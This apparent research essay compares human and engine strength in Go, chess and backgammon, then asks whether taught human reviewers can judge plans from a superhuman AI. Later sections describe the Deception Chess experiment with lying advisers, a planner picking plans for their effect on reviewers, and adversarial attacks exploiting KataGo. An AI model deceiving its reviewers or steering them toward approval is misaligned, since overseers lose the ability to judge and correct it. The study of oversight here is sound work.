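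We can also use handicaps to compare Shin with the AlphaGo that beat Lee. AlphaGo's three-stone gain during 2016 was worth nearly 40 points. In 2020 Wu thought KataGo was very likely much stronger than the version that beat Lee, and likely stronger than AlphaGo Zero. If today's KataGo is at least 40 points stronger than the AlphaGo that beat Lee, and Shin is 18.5 points weaker than KataGo, then Shin is more than 20 points stronger than that AlphaGo.

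This calculation probably overestimates Shin's strength, because the three stones may exaggerate AlphaGo's progress and because he had a large time advantage. If KataGo is only 20 points above the March version, and Shin would need 30 points with less favourable settings, he is 10 points weaker than that version. Different reasonable assumptions can therefore shift his estimated strength relative to it by more than two stones.

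The lag hardly depends, however, on which version of AlphaGo Shin is level with, because AlphaGo improved so quickly. It is about 10.3 years if he is level with the version of March 2016, and about 9.5 years if he is level with the much stronger version of December 2016. Ten years is therefore a good estimate, even though we know little about how Shin would do against either version.

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, visited South Korea in April 2026, and someone proposed a match between Shin and AlphaGo, which would have been a direct test. Google's side opposed the match, according to the report that announced the KataGo match.

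Since the end of 2016, the best humans have fallen more years behind the best engine, but the gap in points may have shrunk. The lag was then less than a year and has since grown by about nine years. The newest AlphaGo at that time was up to 40 points stronger than the version that had beaten Lee, while Shin needed a handicap of about 18.5 points in 2026, or perhaps 30 under stricter conditions. The gap in points may instead have grown if DeepMind's figure of three stones between the two versions was much too high.

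### What yearly rematches could settle

The sponsors plan to repeat the match every year with that year's top-ranked player. According to Morse, the handicap would stay at two stones next time, but KataGo may get its handicap mode and be allowed to think during the human's turns. If Shin wins again, the organisers could reduce the handicap, perhaps to an ordinary game without komi. Shin has said he would like to try less favourable conditions.

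Such changes would help find conditions that make the match even, but they would make it harder to see a trend. If Shin lost the next match, the cause could be the handicap mode, the additional thinking time, a stronger network or bad luck. The organisers could avoid much of this confusion by keeping the time limits and settings the same for several years and adjusting only the komi.

Because KataGo is open source, researchers could use the 2026 network and hardware for some games and the newest network for others. Games against the 2026 version would show how much the human had improved, and the others would show the current gap, including the engine's gains since 2026.

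Three games a year would still be too few to detect small changes. With a standard deviation of 8 points, the average margin of three games has a 95% confidence interval of about ±9 points. For the difference between two years, the interval is about ±13 points, the value of a full move. Measuring the average to within 3 points would take about 28 games. Ten yearly matches under constant conditions would measure a steady trend to within about one point per year.

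The players would also have to finish lost games instead of resigning, so that every game produces a margin. If someone else becomes the top-ranked player, Shin should keep playing for a few years as well, because otherwise a change of champion could look like a change in the gap.

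## Whether engines are near the limit of perfect play

In a board game with fixed rules and no dice, each side has a best result it can force, even if nobody knows what it is. A perfect player always gets at least this result, and no engine can do better than this against a perfect player. The argument that human progress must narrow the gap depends on how close today's engines are to perfect play.

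Suppose that over a game the human loses H points compared with perfect play and the engine loses E points. Then

gap = H − E

E cannot fall below zero, so better engines can widen the gap by at most E. If the human improves by more than E, the gap narrows however much the engines improve. If E is close to zero, almost any human improvement narrows the gap in points, even if the engine still wins nearly every game.

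Shin Jin-seo's match suggests a gap of about 18.5 points. How far it could still grow depends on KataGo's distance from perfect play:

| KataGo's distance from perfect play | Largest future gap if Shin does not improve |
|---|---|
| 2 points | 20.5 points |
| 7 points | 25.5 points |
| 14 points | 32.5 points |

If engines are 2 points short of perfect play, the gap between them and professionals could hardly grow, but if they are 14 points short, it could still grow by three quarters. In that case, the roughly 3 points that professionals gained in the opening would not guarantee that the gap narrows.

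The formula also treats H as fixed, but people make more mistakes in confusing positions. In the interview with Morse, Lantz compares this with poker, where perfect play against a drunk tourist wins less money than it could. Even an engine that never made a mistake could learn to provoke more human mistakes, as Leela's odds networks did in chess. The handicap it can give a particular person could therefore keep growing even after the quality of its moves reaches the limit.

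### Estimates for Go

Morse is fairly confident that KataGo is within one full stone of perfect play, which he puts at about 14 points. He is less sure that it is within komi, or 7 to 8 points. He assumes a perfect opponent who does not know KataGo's particular weaknesses.

Morse's main reason is that the best engines barely beat each other. When KataGo plays itself, the lead moves by tenths of a point, and Morse finds almost no tactical oversights. In one such game, he thought KataGo had overlooked a clever move some 50 moves ahead that eventually won the game by 2 points. The person who had run the game checked the engine's data and found that KataGo's search had included the move all along. KataGo had chosen that line as the most complicated way to try to avoid losing by a point.

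Players' guesses about how far they are from perfect play roughly agree with this. A participant in the forum thread *How much stronger can AI be?* recalls Shin saying that he was about three stones from perfect play and would bet everything he had on a four-stone game against God. Three stones are worth 32.5 points, and Shin is 18.5 points behind KataGo, so KataGo would be 14 points from perfect play. The exact match with Morse's figure is a coincidence, since Shin's remark is undated and comes from someone's memory.

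In unusual positions, KataGo can be much more than one stone from perfect play. Husna and Müller cite a program trained only to exploit KataGo's weaknesses, which won more than 97% of its games even when KataGo used some search. KataGo misjudged whether certain groups of stones were safe when one group surrounded another. Its developers have since trained it on such positions, and Morse says the obvious versions of the attack no longer work, but he believes KataGo has many other weaknesses that are harder for people to describe. His one-stone estimate therefore applies to ordinary games, not the worst case.

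### KataGo against an exact solver

The exact solver that Husna and Müller used to test KataGo works only on endgames in which safe stones divide the unsettled parts of the board into small independent areas. The solver calculates what each area is worth to either side and combines these values to find the best move, so it does not need to search the whole board. It can solve puzzles with solutions longer than 60 moves.

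The starting point was 22 problems from a book on the mathematics of Go endgames. White moves first in each and wins by half a point if both sides play perfectly. The researchers redrew the problems so that the solver could read them, then generated easier positions from them. They let KataGo examine 100 positions per move and counted how often it chose an optimal move:

| Test set | Positions | Optimal move chosen |
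|---|---|---|
| Original problems | 22 | 73.6% |
| Redrawn problems | 22 | 77.3% |
| Positions from perfectly played games | 126 | 98.3% |
| Simplified versions of one problem | 371 | 99.7% |

The original problems usually have only one or two winning moves, while many of the easier positions have four to ten.

KataGo then played full matches against the solver, searching up to 500 positions per move. It won every game that began from the simplified problem, but only 109 of the 120 (90.8%) that began from the perfectly played games (Haque, Husna and colleagues, 2024, *Evaluating Strong Engines Against Perfect Endgame Play*). White should win from all 120 of those positions, and the solver did so when it played White. Because one wrong move loses the game, a small error rate is enough to produce this result. A player who errs on 1.7% of moves will lose about 9% of games that require five or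 six decisions.

More search did not reliably help. As the researchers doubled the search limit ten times, to 102,400 positions, the strong network's success rate first rose and then fell. In one of the original problems, KataGo never settled on the only winning move, even after searching more than 200,000 positions. It estimated White's chance of winning at about a third, when the true value was 100%.

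Haque and colleagues conclude that such engines are not close to perfect play. Their view and Morse's are about different things, so the two need not conflict. Losing a single point can turn a half-point win for White into a loss, so KataGo may have lost little more than a point in each of its eleven defeats. Husna and Müller found that KataGo often preferred a simple capture worth slightly less than the best move. Haque and colleagues also note that both Black and White win games when an engine plays itself, which could not happen with perfect play. But with a fair komi of about 7 and an actual komi of 6.5 or 7.5, a single lost point can change the winner in these games too.

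The study therefore proves that KataGo is not perfect, but an engine that loses only a few points per game could produce the same results. The puzzles are also harder than most endgames, because mathematicians composed them to contain many moves of nearly equal value. They don't test the opening or middle game, where an engine has more chances to lose points.

### Draws in chess

Experts have long believed that chess is a draw with perfect play. The Spectator's *Lengthy Correspondence* (2022) quotes Wilhelm Steinitz, the first world champion, as saying that all experts conceded this in his day. Nobody has proved it, but if it is true, engines should draw more of their games as they approach perfection.

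Stockfish's developers say that draw rates between the top engines approach 100% from balanced openings, especially in slower games on powerful hardware. In a test reported in the forum thread *HERT book is drawish*, Stockfish 11 drew 71.4% of 500 games against itself, and Stockfish 16.1 drew 93.8% from the same set of openings.

The highest draw rates come from correspondence chess, where a game can last more than a year and the rules let players use engines. In *Not all draws are the same*, Nickel (2025) puts the draw rate at around 98% in many tournaments. According to Tani (2026), in *Report of the Title Tournament Commissioner*, the 34th world championship final began in December 2024, and the 54% of games finished by August 2026 were all draws.

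Jon Edwards won the 32nd world correspondence chess championship with only two more wins than losses, and one of his wins came from an opponent's clerical error. His *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess* (2023) contrasts this with the fifth championship, which Hans Berliner won with twelve more wins than losses. Edwards used to beat opponents by researching openings more deeply than their engines could search. In his last final he found a promising plan, but it needed more than 50 moves without a capture or pawn move, and the rules allow a draw after 50.

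The Top Chess Engine Championship seems to show the opposite trend. In Chessdom's table of its 100-game finals, draws fell from 81 in the 2018–19 season to 36 in 2026. Lopsided openings explain much of this. *Season 27 superfinal statistics* (2025) reports that in that season's final, which had 47% draws, the engines had almost no freedom to choose their openings and played each one in a pair of games.

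These finals are still evidence against perfect play. Two perfect players who played each opening twice, swapping sides, would score equally in every pair of games. Stockfish beat Reckless 59–41 in 2026, so at least Reckless must have made mistakes that changed results.

Kaufman accepts that engines miss many winning moves, but he doubts that positions with such moves still arise when the engines start from sound openings and have enough time. In *Testing depend largely on good Openings* (2022), he argues that engines have little room left to improve from the normal starting position. Another participant replied with an opening in which a version of Komodo Dragon, using ten seconds per move and no prepared openings, reached a lost position by move 15. Kaufman answered that top engines with about eight times as much search almost never lose this way.

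Kenneth Regan, a computer scientist who models chess skill, has estimated that perfect play would rate no higher than 3500 or 3600. In *Truth From Zero?*, written soon after AlphaZero beat Stockfish, he justifies this by supposing that slightly randomised versions of the champion programs could score 10–15% against any strategy. By the Elo formula, such a score would put perfect play 300 to 380 points above those programs. Stockfish has since gained about that many points in its developers' tests, but most of the gain was measured using openings and opponents that make it hard to compare with Regan's figures.

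Chess engines are therefore probably close to the limit from the normal starting position and further from it in difficult positions. So the best humans would get closer to the engines by making fewer mistakes, but their score against the engines would barely improve until they could hold draws.

### Backgammon and checkers

Backgammon has dice, so even a perfect player loses many games. Perfect play means choosing the move with the best average result over all future rolls. Players measure skill by an error rate. *Confidence intervals for PR* (Madsen, 2025) defines it as the average error per decision, leaving out forced and trivial decisions. The usual scale multiplies this average by 500, so a rate of 2.5 means losing an average of half a percent of the stake per decision.

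| Player or title | Error rate |
|---|---|
| Master title | 6.5 or lower |
| Grandmaster title | 4 or lower |
| Zdenek Zizka, 2025 champion | 2.72 |
| Masayuki Mochizuki, best tournament (2021) | 2.11 |
| Snowie 4, an older engine | 1.24 |
| eXtreme Gammon 2 (2012), depending on settings | 0.64 to 0.11 |

The title standards come from USBGF's *Backgammon Masters Awarding Body (BMAB)*, the players' results from the tournament site Backgammon Galaxy, and the engines' rates from a study on eXtreme Gammon's website.

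The ceiling argument works much better in backgammon than in Go. At its strongest setting, eXtreme Gammon could improve its error rate by only 0.11, while Mochizuki's best tournament was 0.61 better than Zizka's winning result in 2025. A champion who permanently improved by 0.61 would narrow the gap even if engines became perfect. But these results come from single tournaments, and Madsen notes that error rates vary a great deal with the decisions a player faces. The results show that the best humans are close to the engines, but they don't show how quickly humans got there.

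The figure of 0.11 may also be too low, because the study graded eXtreme Gammon 2 using the engine itself. The engine played out each disputed position at least 1,296 times, and the results were averaged. This removes much of the error in a single judgement, but not mistakes that the engine makes in every playout.

Jonathan Schaeffer and colleagues proved in 2007 that checkers is a draw if neither side makes a mistake. An engine that follows their solution from the starting position makes no mistakes, so E is zero, its lowest possible value, and the gap equals what the human loses through mistakes. Every human improvement narrows the gap by the same amount, and a draw is the best result anyone can get against that engine.

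### Shared errors and new architectures

Close games between engines are weaker evidence of perfect play than they seem. Two engines that each lose 20 points per game compared with perfect play will finish almost level, especially if they learned in similar ways and misjudge the same positions. In correspondence chess, both players usually consult the same few engines. If those engines overlook a win, the players are likely to miss it too and draw the game.

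Experts have mistaken strong play for nearly perfect play before. Awari is a board game in which players move seeds around a row of pits and capture them. Two of the best Awari programs had a reputation for nearly perfect play until researchers solved the game in 2002. Husna and Müller recount that one program had chosen a correct move only 82% of the time, and the other 87%. Many of the wrong moves may have made little difference, but nobody had known how common they were.

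Researchers could use stronger engines to test for shared errors in chess. Edwards recently analysed his old correspondence games with modern engines and found serious mistakes in almost all of them. In a few years, researchers could do the same with the draws of 2025. If much stronger engines with a different design found few missed wins, the case that today's engines are near the limit would be considerably better.

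New designs, such as KataGo's switch to transformers and Stockfish's latest network, also continue to make engines stronger. In its developers' tests, Stockfish 19 won more than three times as many pairs of games against its predecessor as it lost. This proves that the older engine was not perfect, but a large rating gain can correspond to a small gain in points.

*Strength as error distribution* (2020) gives a rough conversion between points on the Go board and Elo. On an empty board with a komi of 7.5, KataGo put Black's chance of winning at 44%, or 6.2% if Black passed. That drop corresponds to 430 Elo, and passing loses about 13 points, so each point on the board is worth some 33 Elo. If KataGo is within a stone of perfect play, a gain of about 430 Elo at this rate would be enough to reach it. The jump between two network designs around the end of 2022 was about that large, at 440 Elo.

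Each point of score is probably worth more Elo as engines play more steadily, so ratings could keep climbing while the gains in points shrink towards zero. Kaufman expects something similar in chess, where he sees no obvious limit to ratings if organisers use lopsided openings. Elo gains therefore can't show how far engines are from perfect play. For Go, the best estimate of that distance remains Morse's 7 to 14 points.

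### Planning without a known limit

In science, engineering and policy, nobody knows of a limit close to what present systems can do. A Go board has 361 points and the rules never change, but a plan for developing a vaccine could nearly always be faster or cheaper, or protect more people. New instruments and discoveries also make new plans possible.

Suppose a planner's plans are worth 80 and its reviewers' best plans are worth 60. After five years of learning from the planner, the reviewers reach 70. If no plan can be worth more than 85, the gap has shrunk from 20 to at most 15. Without that limit, the planner might have reached 100, and the gap would have grown to 30 even though the reviewers learned just as much.

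Some narrower tasks do have limits. A fixed list of deliveries has a shortest route, and physics caps the efficiency of a heat engine. Once a planner is within 1% of such a limit, a better planner can add at most that 1%, and reviewers who keep learning will catch up. But the limit on a heat engine's efficiency does not settle whether a government should build power stations or insulate houses, and most of a plan's value can depend on that kind of choice.

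Edwards regards correspondence chess as an early warning for accountants, doctors, lawyers and other professionals. He may be right that AI will put their work under pressure, but the many draws in correspondence chess are a poor model for how those professions will change. Players with strong engines draw because chess allows a result that neither side can improve on, whereas two hospitals with equally good AI systems could both find better treatments every year.

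Slow progress would not show that planners had reached a limit. In 2015, Go professionals could reasonably have thought that little was left to discover in the opening, but engines found better moves shortly afterward.

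## Whether a taught expert can judge plans beyond their own skill

If planning skill has no nearby limit, planners may stay ahead of their reviewers indefinitely. But reviewers only have to judge plans, not devise them, and many things are easier to check than to produce. Anyone can check a completed sudoku in a minute or two, even if it took hours to solve. A move in Go or chess is harder to check, because looking at the move isn't enough to prove that it is good.

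The checking margin is how far beyond their own playing or planning strength a reviewer can still judge correctly. On a rating scale,

checking margin = rating of the strongest planner the reviewer can judge − reviewer's own rating

Here "can judge" means meeting a chosen standard, such as assessing 95% of proposals correctly. A reviewer rated 2000 who can judge planners rated up to 2300 has a margin of 300 points. Suppose teaching raises the reviewer's rating to 2100 and the highest planner rating they can judge to 2350. The margin shrinks to 250, but the reviewer can now judge stronger planners. The safety rule depends mainly on that upper limit and on whether it rises as fast as the frontier.

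A margin can exist because players often miss a good move by never thinking of it. Suppose a player chooses the best move in 40 of 100 positions, considers but rejects it in 15, and never thinks of it in 45. The player chose the best move in 73% of the 55 positions where they considered it. If they judged the other 45 moves equally well once someone pointed them out, they would accept 33 more, for a total of 73. The real gain would probably be smaller, since players often overlook a move because it looks wrong.

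A fair test of the margin must also include bad plans. Otherwise, a reviewer who approves everything would pass without distinguishing good plans from bad ones.

### How researchers looked for new ideas in AlphaZero

*Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known attempt to teach experts a superhuman engine's ideas. The researchers searched AlphaZero, DeepMind's self-taught chess engine, for ideas that people lack, then tried to teach them to four grandmasters. An earlier paper, *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, showed that many familiar chess concepts could be predicted from the numbers inside the network, although AlphaZero had trained without human games. This made the later search plausible, because a network that represents known ideas in a readable form may represent unknown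 ones the same way.

A neural network processes a position in layers, and each layer produces a list of numbers called activations. Schut and colleagues assumed that a concept corresponds to a direction in the space of these activations. They represent the direction as a vector v, whose dot product with the activations is larger when the concept is present.

The researchers first looked for layers that might contain new concepts by counting how many independent directions the activations covered. In layer 19, activations from AlphaZero's games covered 8,269 directions and those from grandmasters' games covered 7,857, about 5% fewer. The difference in layer 23, which helps choose the move, was about 3%. The positions in AlphaZero's games were no more varied, so the additional directions seem to come from how the network interprets the positions, though they aren't necessarily useful concepts.

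To find advanced concepts, they compared two versions of AlphaZero that were 75 Elo points apart and picked positions where the two disagreed about the best move. In each position, AlphaZero's search provides a preferred line of play and several inferior ones. The researchers then looked for the simplest vector that separates the preferred line from an inferior one:

minimise ‖v‖₁ subject to v·z⁺(t) ≥ v·z⁻(t) at every step t

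In this formula, z⁺(t) and z⁻(t) are the activations after t moves of the preferred and the inferior line. ‖v‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the numbers in v. Minimising this sum sets most of the numbers to zero, which makes v less likely to mix several concepts. The constraints must require some minimum difference between the two lines, because otherwise a vector of zeros would satisfy them. If a plan works by preventing something, the inequality is reversed. The problem is convex, so any local minimum is also a global minimum.

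This search needs no human labels, which is essential for finding ideas that people have no name for. The researcher Collin Burns has argued that unsupervised methods should also work on superhuman systems, according to *Unsupervised methods for concept discovery in AlphaZero*, a post on the AI safety forum LessWrong.

Many of the resulting vectors are useless because they describe a familiar idea or fit only one position. Schut and colleagues therefore applied two filters. For the first, they used an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero as a student, which had to agree with the finished version's best move in fewer than 20% of the positions that illustrated the concept. They trained the student to imitate the finished version in some of these positions and tested it on others. Students trained on a concept learned much faster than those trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games.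 This step, including the search for a suitable student, removed 97.6% of the vectors.

The second filter tested for novelty. A vector passed if the researchers could reconstruct it more accurately from the main directions in AlphaZero's games than from those in human games. This removed 27.1% of the remaining vectors, so fewer than 18 of every 1,000 candidates survived both filters.

These percentages do not measure how much of AlphaZero's knowledge people could learn. The rejected vectors include noise, familiar ideas, and perhaps real knowledge too complicated to teach. The method also misses any concept that does not correspond to a single direction. The grandmasters saw only concepts that had already passed a test of teachability, so their results do not show whether people could learn the others.

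Another study suggests the rest could be large. In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) examined a network that plays at grandmaster level. Its early layers encoded human concepts, such as control of the centre, with up to 85% accuracy. Accuracy fell to 50–65% in the deeper layers, which the researchers credit with the network's superior play. A reviewer may therefore find the most important part of an engine's decision the hardest to recognise. But people can sometimes learn a pattern they can't put into words.

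### What the four grandmasters learned

All four grandmasters held or had held a world championship title. Each worked on three or four concepts, with four puzzles per concept in each of three phases. In the first phase, they looked for the best move without help. In the second, they saw the same puzzles with AlphaZero's preferred lines. In the third, they solved new puzzles based on the same concepts. The researchers never named or explained the concepts, so the grandmasters had to work them out from examples.

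| Grandmaster | Solved before teaching | Solved after teaching | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +42 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 | +25 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +17 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 | +9 |

The players, who are among the strongest in the world, together solved 13 of 52 puzzles (25%) before seeing a handful of examples and 24 of 51 (47%) afterwards, a large improvement for players at that level. Scores rose on eight of the thirteen concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two.

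The evidence for this improvement is weaker than the published statistics suggest. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error of 0.12. But if scores rise on eight concepts, stay level on three and fall on two, for a total gain of 11 puzzles, the standard error across the thirteen concepts must be at least 0.32. The 95% confidence interval would then run from about 0.2 to 1.5 puzzles per concept, or wider. The improvement is probably real, but its size is very uncertain.

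There was also no control group. The grandmasters may have learned only that the answers in this study tended to be strange, and started looking for strange moves. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this possibility but think that players at this level already search for such moves routinely. They could have tested it by teaching some grandmasters with unrelated positions from AlphaZero's games, as they did with the student network.

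The grandmaster with the lowest first score gained the most and the one with the highest gained the least. Chance could easily produce this pattern, so it is weak evidence that teaching mainly helps weaker players. A grandmaster who was unlucky in the first twelve puzzles would tend to do better in the next twelve without learning anything. The concepts also differed between grandmasters, and some may have been harder than others.

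Nobody tested whether the grandmasters used the concepts in later games or still remembered them after a month. The grandmasters also had limited time to study each example, and Schut and colleagues suggest they could have learned more with extra time or a chance to try their own moves against AlphaZero.

The scores' main limitation as evidence about the checking margin is that they measure how well the grandmasters found AlphaZero's moves, not how well they judged them. The grandmasters' comments are more relevant. In one position, a grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural central square, while AlphaZero first used the bishop to provoke a pawn move and then retreated it to the same square. The pawn move weakens the black king's position, so White can later give up the queen for a bishop and a knight and still stand better. Without the pawn move, the sacrifice loses.

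In another position, the grandmaster missed AlphaZero's quiet queen move but afterwards explained its purpose well. The move stopped an enemy knight, protected a pawn and prepared an unusual advance on the other side of the board. Another comment described a solution as a "very nice idea which is hard to spot". These players could apparently appreciate moves they had failed to find, which a checking margin requires.

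But the grandmasters knew that the moves came from AlphaZero. Experts can usually think of a reason for a move they are told is brilliant, and they might have explained a bad move just as fluently. In a direct test, half of the grandmasters would study the relevant concept and the other half would study unrelated positions. They would all then choose between AlphaZero's move and a plausible but inferior one, without being told which was which. If the first group picked AlphaZero's move more often, teaching would have improved their ability to judge moves.

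### Good calculation and poor judgement

To judge a plan, a player has to work out where it leads and how good that outcome is. Morse's comparison of Shin Jin-seo with KataGo, in the interview with Lantz, suggests that the best human Go player already matches the engine at working out where a plan leads, but not at judging the outcome. This is one teacher's opinion, and Shin had much more time to think, but the opinion is consistent with how people and KataGo evaluate a position.

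Morse counts the territory each side has secured and then considers the unsettled areas. If Black needs 30 more points from those areas to win, Morse asks whether Black's stones there are strong enough to get them. KataGo combines hundreds of internal signals into one estimate, and most of these signals match no concept a person could name. It can therefore show a reviewer the moves it expects, but it cannot give a reason for its estimate that the reviewer could check.

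A reviewer who calculates well but has poor judgement can still catch large mistakes. Suppose two plans lead to different final positions, and the reviewer's estimate of each has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 3 points. The error in the comparison then has a standard deviation of 3 × √2, or about 4.2 points. The reviewer will prefer the better plan only 59% of the time if it is better by 1 point, but 88% of the time if it is better by 5 points and 99% if it is better by 10.

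This calculation assumes that the planner does not choose plans for their effect on the reviewer. Suppose the planner has 100 equally good plans and presents the one that looks best to the reviewer. The reviewer will overrate it by about 7.5 points on average, even though the reviewer's errors over all 100 plans average zero. A planner trained to win approval could select plans this way without intending to deceive.

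In Go, a reviewer can partly replace judgement with calculation by having the engine continue its line until the board is simple enough to score, and by testing the replies that worry them. But they can follow only a few of the possible branches. With a new medicine or a change in the law, nobody can carry out the whole plan before approving it.

Experts can also practise judgement by immediately checking their own estimates against an engine's. But years of such feedback have evidently not removed this part of the gap, even for Shin, and Morse thinks humans can't weigh every detail correctly.

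### Choosing among advisers who may lie

A reviewer may also face a planner that tries to steer them toward the wrong choice. *Deception Chess* (Zane, 2023), a LessWrong post, describes a small experiment on this problem. A weak player received advice from three stronger players during a game against a computer. One adviser was honest, and the other two secretly tried to make the weak player lose. All three could explain their suggestions and criticise the others.

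In the first game, the weak player, Alex, played at roughly 800–900 on the US rating scale, and the advisers at 1500–1600. Zane, the honest adviser, estimated that the computer opponent played at 1200–1300. By the Elo formula, a player of Alex's strength would score about 9% against it alone, but Alex won with the advisers' help.

Alex concentrated on judging the moves instead of working out who was lying. Alex trusted moves that all three advisers supported, avoided positions that seemed risky, and found judging suggestions much easier than finding good moves alone. Alex's account is the clearest description of a checking margin in these experiments, but it is one player's impression of one game.

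Yet Alex was wrong about the advisers, and at the end put a 70% probability on one of the liars being honest. That adviser had given mostly good advice to build trust and planned to exploit it later, but the computer began making serious mistakes after about move 25 and the game ended too soon. The adviser thought another 15 moves would probably have been enough to sabotage Alex.

The advisers also misjudged the position. At one point they all thought a queen move was best, but one of the liars talked Alex out of it by inventing a worry that the queen might get trapped. An engine later showed that the queen could indeed be trapped, so the lie saved Alex from a possibly decisive mistake that the honest adviser had recommended. Alex later rejected the honest adviser's good pawn sacrifice because it looked suspicious. Honest advisers may therefore need to offer slightly worse moves that are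 easier to trust.

In the second game, the weak player, Max, was new to chess. The three advisers were rated about 1900 on Chess.com, and the computer opponent's official rating of 1400 probably overstated its strength. Short of time, Max took a rook on a dishonest adviser's suggestion, although the honest adviser had insisted that the move was a terrible blunder. It let the opponent capture Max's queen, and Max soon lost.

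Max was better than Alex at spotting liars, but he lost, while Alex won despite trusting the wrong adviser. After the game, Max said he had been sure that the adviser behind the blunder was lying. He hadn't realised that there were two liars, but once he knew, he named the other one with 90% confidence. Spotting a liar doesn't help much if the reviewer can't tell which of the remaining suggestions is good.

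The wider skill gap made honest explanations less useful. Max could not follow more than one or two moves ahead, so the advisers had to argue from general principles, which the liars could do as easily as the honest adviser. An expert can describe almost any move as active, safe or flexible, and only the details of the position show whether the description matters.

People disagreed about how to interpret Max's loss. Zane thought that the short time limit and Max's confusion about chess notation made the game a poor model of an expert overseeing AI. One reader answered that human overseers will also be confused and pressed for time, so an experiment should include those conditions. Another objected that a beginner who confuses the notation would lose even with three honest advisers. Games with only honest advisers would show how much of the damage came from deception.

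Zane organised only these two games. They differ in the players, the skill gap and the opponent, so they cannot show how quickly a checking margin shrinks as the gap grows. A reader later suggested letting language models play all the roles, with access to chess engines of various strengths. That would make hundreds of games possible, but the results might not apply to human reviewers.

### A weakness that people learned to exploit

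A reviewer who is much weaker overall can still know something that a superhuman engine gets wrong. The program trained to exploit KataGo's misjudgement of whether certain groups of stones are safe is one example. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) reports that this program could win even when KataGo examined up to ten million positions per move, so more calculation did not reliably correct the misjudgement.

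The attacking program beats an engine that beats every professional, but it is otherwise a poor player. Tony Wang, one of the researchers and a novice at Go, beat it by 65.5 and 36.5 points in two games listed in *Human games*. No single rating scale can describe these results, because a scale such as Elo works only if a player who is better against one opponent is better against all of them.

Kellin Pelrine, a member of the same team, learned the attack by studying the program's games. Engadget's *Human convincingly beats AI at Go with help from a bot* describes Pelrine as a strong amateur. Without computer help during play, Pelrine won 14 of 15 games against a version of KataGo that was then the strongest bot available on the Go server KGS. In the remaining game the attack worked, but the bot was far enough ahead to win anyway. Pelrine also won a game after giving the bot nine stones, a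 head start of about 110 points by the arithmetic that values two stones at 19.5 points.

The same weakness affected several other superhuman engines, including Leela Zero and FineArt, according to *Adversarial policies in Go*. Professionals had studied with such engines for years, but only a machine search exposed the weakness clearly enough for Pelrine to learn it. After that, a person could learn to exploit it from game records alone.

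KataGo's retraining against this weakness began in December 2022 and stopped the original attack. But in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) trained new programs to attack the improved networks. The table combines their results with a figure from the team's summary, *Beyond the Board*.

| KataGo network | New attack | Positions KataGo examined per move | Attacker's wins |
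|---|---|---|---|
| December 2023 | variant of the original | 4,096 | 65% |
| December 2023 | same variant | 65,536 | 27% |
| December 2023 | a different weakness | 512 | 91% |
| May 2024 | another variant | 65,536 | 56% |

Tseng and colleagues also tried a more thorough defence, in which an attacker and a defender trained against each other for nine rounds. The final defender beat all the earlier attackers but lost 42% of its games to the last one, even when it examined 65,536 positions per move. A newly trained attacker then won 81% of its games against the final defender when the defender examined 512 positions per move. Training this attacker took less than 5% of the computing power used for the defence.

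Tseng and colleagues suspect that the main cause of the weakness is training by self-play. The dangerous shapes rarely occur when an engine plays itself, so it has few examples to learn from. The type of network seems to matter less, since the attack also worked on the team's own transformer engine. KataGo's recent switch to transformers may therefore not remove the weakness.

People find the variants about equally easy to handle because they understand the general idea behind them, whereas the engines had to learn much of it again for each variant. A taught reviewer could therefore recognise a mistake in such a position that a far stronger player would miss. How far reviewers can judge beyond their own playing skill depends on the kind of decision. Teaching them to spot local faults can extend that range where it matters without making them much better players.

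However, this fault may be unusually easy to teach, since Morse thinks it became famous partly because people could understand it. Pelrine could also steer each game towards the weakness, whereas a reviewer would have to recognise it in whatever plan the planner proposed, perhaps among hundreds of sound ones.

An institution could use a machine to search each new planner for faults, then teach reviewers the ones that people can recognise. It would need to repeat the search after every update, because retraining can remove one fault and leave a close variant. A search that finds nothing would be weak evidence of safety. KataGo's December 2023 network held up well against the original attack but then lost most of its games to the next one.

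## What the gap implies for the cost of requiring plans people understand

Teaching reviewers to judge strong plans helps only if the planner has to submit its plans before anyone carries them out. A single AI agent may form plans internally and act on them without people ever seeing them. Eric Drexler's alternative, which he calls an open agency, uses separate systems to propose, assess and carry out plans.

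People state a goal, and generative models (the kind of AI that writes text on request) propose many different plans for reaching it. Other systems criticise and compare the plans to help select one. Others carry it out in small steps, within a budget and a schedule, while independent monitors watch the results and guide any changes. Drexler means this for large projects, such as building a factory or developing a drug, and thinks a single agent is fine for board games. The arrangement doesn't limit ability, so very powerful models could fill any of these roles.

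Drexler expects people to be able to read the plans, with some caveats, because the planner has to write them down for other systems to carry out. Poorly explained plans are "good candidates for rejection". The safety rule is stricter, because reviewers must reject every plan they do not understand, even if all the other systems rate it highly. What this gives up is

legibility cost = value of the best plan available − value of the best plan the reviewers understand

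If the best vaccination plan would protect 80 million people and the best one that reviewers understand would protect 70 million, the legibility cost is 10 million fewer people protected. It cannot be negative, because every plan the reviewers understand would still be available without the requirement. It does not include the harm from bad plans that reviewers approve by mistake.

### A simple model of the cost

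Suppose, purely as an illustration, that one Elo scale measures both planners and reviewers, and that reviewers understand every plan up to their own strength plus their checking margin. Then

cost = planner's strength − (reviewers' strength + checking margin)

or zero if the result is negative. Let the planner start 400 points above the reviewers, who have a margin of 200. The planner either gains 50 points every year or gains 50 in the first year and then stops. The reviewers gain 10 points a year in both cases.

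| Year | Cost if the planner keeps improving | Cost if the planner stops after one year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 200 | 200 |
| 1 | 240 | 240 |
| 3 | 320 | 220 |
| 5 | 400 | 200 |
| 10 | 600 | 150 |

The rating loss from the rule doubles in five years if the planner keeps improving. If the planner stops improving, the loss is back at its starting level by year five and reaches zero in year 25. By the Elo formula, a planner without the rule would score 76% against one with it when the loss is 200 points, and 91% when it is 400. As the loss grows, a company that keeps the rule would fall further behind a competitor that drops it, even though its reviewers get better every year.

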